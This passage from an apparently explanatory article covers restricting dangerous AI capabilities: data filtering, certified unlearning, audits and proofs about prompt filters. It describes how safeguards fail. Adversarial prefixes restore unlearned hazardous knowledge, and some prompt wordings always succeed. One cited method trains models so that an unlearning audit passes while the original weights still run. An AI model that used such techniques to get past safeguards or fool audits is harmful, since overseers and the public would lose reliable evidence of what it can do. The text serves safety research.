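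K3's low starting score may be unusual. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an outside evaluation in which K3 scored 32.2% overall and leading US models averaged 76.2%. NIST calls those results preliminary, and the evaluators had switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may have learned largely from the answers of Anthropic's Claude. Claude's safeguards block advanced requests about hacking, so training data taken from its answers would lack that material. The claim that K3 learned from Claude rests on an accusation by a US official, but it would explain why K3 was good at programming yet poor at hacking, and why more practice closed the gap so quickly.

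The removal also started late. Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training on top, so whatever K3 had learned about security in its original training was already in the weights. According to Maier, the company traced the growth in hacking ability to security content in a middle phase of training and to security exercises in the later practice, and removed both. The remaining practice could still have taught the model to use what K3 had learned, as light fine-tuning restores an ability after unlearning. Some security material must also have passed the filter, because ordinary code is full of bug reports and repairs.

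Finally, the test supplies much of the specialist knowledge by giving the model the flawed code and a hint. O'Brien and colleagues' prompts similarly included a paper's abstract, and the filtered biology models also did well with that help. A test in which the model had to find the flaw itself might show a larger effect of filtering, or a smaller one if general coding skill matters most for that step.

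Moonshot's comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. Training two models from scratch, one with security texts and one without, and giving both the same coding and hacking tests would distinguish them better. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts found in a small share of documents, and hazardous biology as WMDP tests it fits that description better than hacking does. The same doubt applies to GRAM. Its cybersecurity module was trained on research papers, while the core was trained on a large collection of ordinary code. Turning the module off made the model worse at predicting security papers, but nobody tested whether it also made the model worse at attacking software.

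## Which guarantees can be proved

Even a thorough test of whether GRAM's models can attack software would cover only the attacks that somebody thought of trying. A developer who sells access to millions of people, or publishes the weights, would prefer a proof. What has to be proved depends on the promise:

- An average-case promise limits how often the target capability shows over a stated collection of inputs.
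- A worst-case promise limits how often it shows on any input whatsoever.
- A tamper-resistance promise still holds after someone has changed the weights.

Vanagas and colleagues make only average-case claims. Their guarantees assume query access and hold in expectation over a declared set of inputs.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a restricted model gives a hazardous answer to 0.1% of the requests for one. A million requests would then produce about 1,000 hazardous answers. If the requests are for instructions on growing a dangerous virus, one such answer may be too many, because the person who gets the instructions can pass them on.

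The average also doesn't show where the failures are. An average of 0.1% could mean that every wording of a request works one time in a thousand, or that 0.1% of wordings always work, in which case anyone who learns one of them succeeds at the first attempt. The restriction could also fail on every request of a type that makes up no more than 0.1% of the collection, and attackers have no reason to choose their requests the way the developer did.

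Behavioural separation has the same weakness. On a four-option test, a model that reliably answers one in fifteen questions correctly and picks at random on the rest scores 30% on average, which still passes if the tolerance is 5 points from the 25% expected by chance.

### Why tests can't prove absence

Testing a model's outputs gives only a lower bound on the worst it can do. A successful attack proves that the worst case is at least that bad, but if an attack fails, the next one may still succeed.

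Testing a random sample of requests from a collection can put an upper limit on the average rate of hazardous answers across that collection. If 3,000 sampled requests produce no hazardous answers, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. That limit still allows 1,000 hazardous answers per million requests, and lowering it to one per million takes about three million requests without a hazardous answer. No such sample covers every prompt, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens.

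A more determined tester often finds capabilities that other tests missed. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), an automatic search found text that restored most of the hazardous capabilities of unlearned models when placed before a question. A tool for decoding answers from a model's layers did little better than chance at every layer after unlearning with RMU, so a tester who used only that tool would have concluded that the unlearning had worked.

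### Certified unlearning

The most developed proofs concern certified unlearning, which defines retrain equivalence in terms of probabilities. This definition comes from differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics without revealing whether they include any one person's record.

Certified methods usually add random noise, so the same procedure can produce many different models. In the definition used by Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, every set O of possible models has to satisfy

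Pr[the unlearned model is in O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[the reference model is in O] + δ,

and the same inequality with the two models swapped. The reference model comes from a procedure that never uses the forget set. A small ε means that the two are hard to tell apart. *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) explains δ as a small probability with which the strict guarantee may fail, and Koloskova and colleagues set it to one in 100,000.

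At ε = 1 the factor e^ε is about 2.72. Anything that happens to the reference model 1% of the time then happens to the unlearned model at most about 2.7% of the time. Another way to read ε is to imagine an observer who at first thinks it equally likely that a model is the unlearned one or the reference. Leaving δ aside, this is how sure the observer can become after inspecting every weight:

| ε | Largest ratio between the probabilities | Greatest possible certainty |
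|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

The definition covers the weights themselves, so it also limits what fine-tuning can recover. Let O be the set of models that regain a capability within 100 steps of some fine-tuning procedure. If the reference model has a 1% chance of being in O, the unlearned model has at most about a 2.7% chance. This guarantees tamper resistance only relative to the reference model. No developer can guarantee that a capability will never return, since anyone with enough data and computing power can teach it to the model again.

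The certificate doesn't promise utility. Setting every weight to zero satisfies the definition perfectly, with ε = 0.

### Why the proofs need noise or simple models

In the earlier example of a model with a single weight, training on all the data gave 1.3 and retraining without the unwanted example gave 1. An observer who sees exactly 1.3 knows which model it is. Adding noise to both can hide the difference, and a standard formula for its standard deviation is

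σ = (gap/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

For a gap of 0.3, with ε = 1 and δ = 1/100,000, σ is about 1.45, so the noise has to be larger than the weight it protects.

A proof therefore needs a limit on the distance between the current weights and the retrained ones. Such limits are easiest to get when the loss is convex, with a single lowest point. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that this distance is at most the length of the current gradient divided by the smallest curvature. If the gradient has length 0.02 and the curvature is at least 0.5 in every direction, the retrained weights are within 0.04, and nobody has to compute them. In an ordinary neural network, a small gradient doesn't show that the retrained weights are close, because the loss has many low points and retraining might have reached a different one.

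The same paper notes that computers round numbers, so a proof about exact arithmetic may not hold for the model a company releases. Over many deletions, rounding errors can build up in a system's stored equations until they no longer match the remaining data, even if the system solves them perfectly. The paper's software checks the finished weights instead. It has certified simple prediction layers on top of a frozen network with 3 billion parameters, which is far from certifying the network itself.

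Some certificates also require the developer to keep the training data. Suppose a model is the largest number in its dataset. The datasets {1, 9} and {8, 9} both give 9. If someone asks to delete the 9, the correct new model is 1 for the first dataset and 8 for the second, but no one can tell which from the old model alone. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) proves limits of this kind for methods given only the data to be forgotten. Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, cite a proof that exact unlearning can require storing the whole dataset, even for linear classifiers. They avoid this requirement by assuming a weaker attacker, who can see only what the system stores.

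### Certificates for neural networks

Koloskova and colleagues need no assumptions about the shape of the loss. They first shrink the weight vector, if necessary, to a maximum length C₀, so that any two models are at most 2C₀ apart. Then they fine-tune on the retained data for T steps with step size γ, capping each gradient at length C₁ and adding noise each time. In the simplest version, the noise per step needs a variance of

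σ² = (9 ln(1/δ) / ε²T) · (C₀ + C₁γT)².

With C₀ = 20, C₁ = 10 and γ = 0.01, the best choice is 200 steps, and the noise at each step then needs about 45 times less variance than noise added all at once. After these steps, the model is fine-tuned in the ordinary way on the retained data to repair the damage.

They tested the method at ε = 1 on a network with 20,000 parameters that sorts small photos into ten categories, after a request to forget a random tenth of the photos. The method reached 40% accuracy after 10 passes through the data, compared with 18 passes for retraining, and 50% after 23 passes, compared with 30. They also certified a small network on top of a larger frozen one that had learned only from public images. On a task with 100 categories, this reached 60% accuracy after 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining. Freezing the larger network was legitimate because it had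 never been trained on the photos to be forgotten, but a language model that learned its virology during pre-training has no part that can be frozen on the same grounds.

The method adds noise to every weight, so the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. At the same noise per weight, it shifts the weights of a model with 7 billion parameters about 590 times as far as those of a model with 20,000. Even a small image model can lose most of its accuracy. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) found that the method cut one such model's accuracy from 88% to below 20%, and that 300 steps of further fine-tuning didn't restore it.

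One remedy adds noise to one block of weights at a time and replaces the worst-case distance 2C₀ with an estimate of the real distance between the original and retrained models. After forgetting a whole category of photos, a network reached 83.4% test accuracy in under a minute, while retraining took 46 minutes and reached 86.1%. But the certificate depends on the accuracy of the estimate, which came from ten pairs of training runs. A developer can reuse one estimate for many similar requests, but for a large language model, twenty training runs would take far more compute than the retraining the developer wanted to avoid.

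Dolgova and Stich also explain why a procedure with a fully worst-case certificate is hard to make much faster than retraining. Suppose a procedure takes a fixed number of steps and gives nearly the same distribution of results from any starting weights. If it misses an accuracy target 5% of the time when it starts from the trained model, then at ε = 1 it misses at most about 14% of the time when it starts from random weights. The procedure could then train a good model from scratch, so it can't be much faster than the best retraining method. By the same reasoning, much of the speed-up that Koloskova and colleagues measured should also be possible from random weights, so their retraining baseline may have been slower than necessary.

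*Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) shows that certified unlearning can need less noise than differential privacy, because it only compares models that share the same retained data. *SoK* (2026) lists several other methods for networks with non-convex losses. However, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls exact unlearning computationally infeasible for large language models.

### Testing a certificate

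A test can refute a certificate but can't confirm one. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, repeatedly trained a model on randomly chosen batches of data, unlearned those batches, and guessed from the final model which batches had been used. If the guesses are right more often than a given ε allows, the true ε must be larger.

Methods without a proof often scored in the tens. The highest score, 142.5, came from applying a method whose proof assumes a convex loss to a network whose loss is not convex. A method's score on one dataset did not reliably predict its score on another. For example, gradient ascent followed by fine-tuning scored 0.17 on Shakespeare's plays and about 80 on photos.

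A certified method from Koloskova and colleagues scored about zero in the audit, which used only six large batches for that method but thousands of single photos for the uncertified ones. With six batches and 100 runs, even perfect guessing would have shown an ε of only about 3. The low score is therefore weak evidence, and the case for the method rests on its proof.

Developers can also build a system to pass an audit. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, compared eleven unlearning methods for language models on forgetting, retained performance, resistance to attackers who try to detect the deletion, and evidence the provider could show to a user. None did well on all four. They added a method that trains some models to widen the difference the audit measures. It then drafts answers with the original model and discards any draft the audit would flag.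 The audit scores match those of a retrained model, but the operator is still running the original weights.

### Forgetting data without losing the capability

Even a perfect unlearning certificate bounds only the influence of the training data chosen for removal. Yoon and colleagues point out that the unlearned model may keep any ability that a model retrained without that data would also have.

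If a model retrained without the removed data would still have a capability, the certificate guarantees that the unlearned model probably keeps it too. Suppose a developer removes fifty virology papers, but a model retrained without them would still pass a test of hazardous knowledge 90% of the time because other papers teach the same things. The retrained model fails 10% of the time, so at ε = 1 the unlearned model fails at most e times as often, or about 27% of the time. It therefore passes at least about 73% of the time.

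*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) argues that unlearning is more limited as a way to control capabilities than as a way to delete data. A model that has lost knowledge of one way to make a harmful substance may find another. A certificate that data has been unlearned can support a claim about a capability only if the developer also shows that a model trained without the data lacks that capability. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models provide such evidence for hazardous biology, but the evidence comes from tests, so the combined argument does not amount to a proof.

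### A limit on filters

Filters don't change the weights, so at most they could provide a worst-case guarantee against people who can only query the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that no efficient filter separate from the model can provide this guarantee in general. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain problems can't be solved quickly.

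It has been proved that, for some language models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell all the prompts that lead to harmful answers from innocent ones. It has also been proved that, for some models and standards of harm, no efficient output filter can tell harmful answers from safe ones, even if it uses more computing time than the model. Filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them face similar barriers.

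These theorems prove that such models exist but don't show that any deployed model is one. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways, but they point out that some computer security weaknesses that seemed contrived later proved real. In 2016, for example, attackers used one to steal over $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. That is a good reason not to treat a filter as proven safe. But the theorems don't give a failure rate for typical use, and they are consistent with Fable 5's outside testers finding no universal jailbreak.

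The theorems also don't rule out every filter. An output filter is easy to build if harm is easy to recognise, and the theorems don't cover a filter that can inspect the model's weights and activations, because it isn't separate from the model. The theorem about prompts doesn't cover a filter with as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues object that a developer with such a filter could use it in place of the untrusted model, and would also have to make sure the filter was aligned. The first objection isn't decisive, because a large network trained only to classify requests can't write the answers.

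### What a worst-case proof would need

A proof that covers every input requires an exact statement of what must not happen. Formal verification can handle simple statements by using the range of possible inputs to calculate a range for each neuron's output. If x and y are both between 0 and 1, a neuron that computes max(0, x − y) also stays between 0 and 1. But the calculated ranges soon become wider than the true ones. A second neuron that computes max(0, y − x) has the same range, so adding the two ranges gives an upper limit of 2, although the neurons' true sum never exceeds 1. Over dozens of layers, these overestimates can make the result useless.

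For hazardous virology, there is no precise statement to prove. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must not help with bomb-making should withhold only step-by-step instructions or also broadly relevant chemistry. A developer could instead specify a fixed list of exam questions. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, running it once on every question proves how it will answer those questions, but not any others.

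Restricting the type of model can make an exact proof possible. For example, if every text were labelled, selective gradient masking would leave the ordinary weights exactly as if the model had never trained on the texts labelled as biology. Deleting the removable part would then achieve perfect unlearning without any noise. But the guarantee depends on the labels, and a developer has to plan for it before pre-training.

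Limiting the number of attempts per user can also help. If every prompt has at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing a hazardous answer, a user with 1,000 attempts has at most a 0.1% chance of getting one. This bound doesn't hold if one in a million is only the average across prompts, because the user might choose a prompt that always works. The operator would also have to stop people from getting more attempts by opening extra accounts.

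Vanagas and colleagues leave open how to get from their average-case separation to a worst-case guarantee in the style of differential privacy. The theorems on erasure, steering and combined restrictions don't provide one, because none of them bounds a capability on every input without assumptions that real models violate. Such a guarantee could require that, for every prompt, the restricted model's answers are nearly as probable under a reference model that lacks the capability. If the probability of a 500-token answer may differ by a factor of at most 2.72, each token's probability may differ by only about 0.2% on average. An operator could enforce this by comparing the two models at every token, but that would require a working copy of the reference model, which the operator could give users instead.
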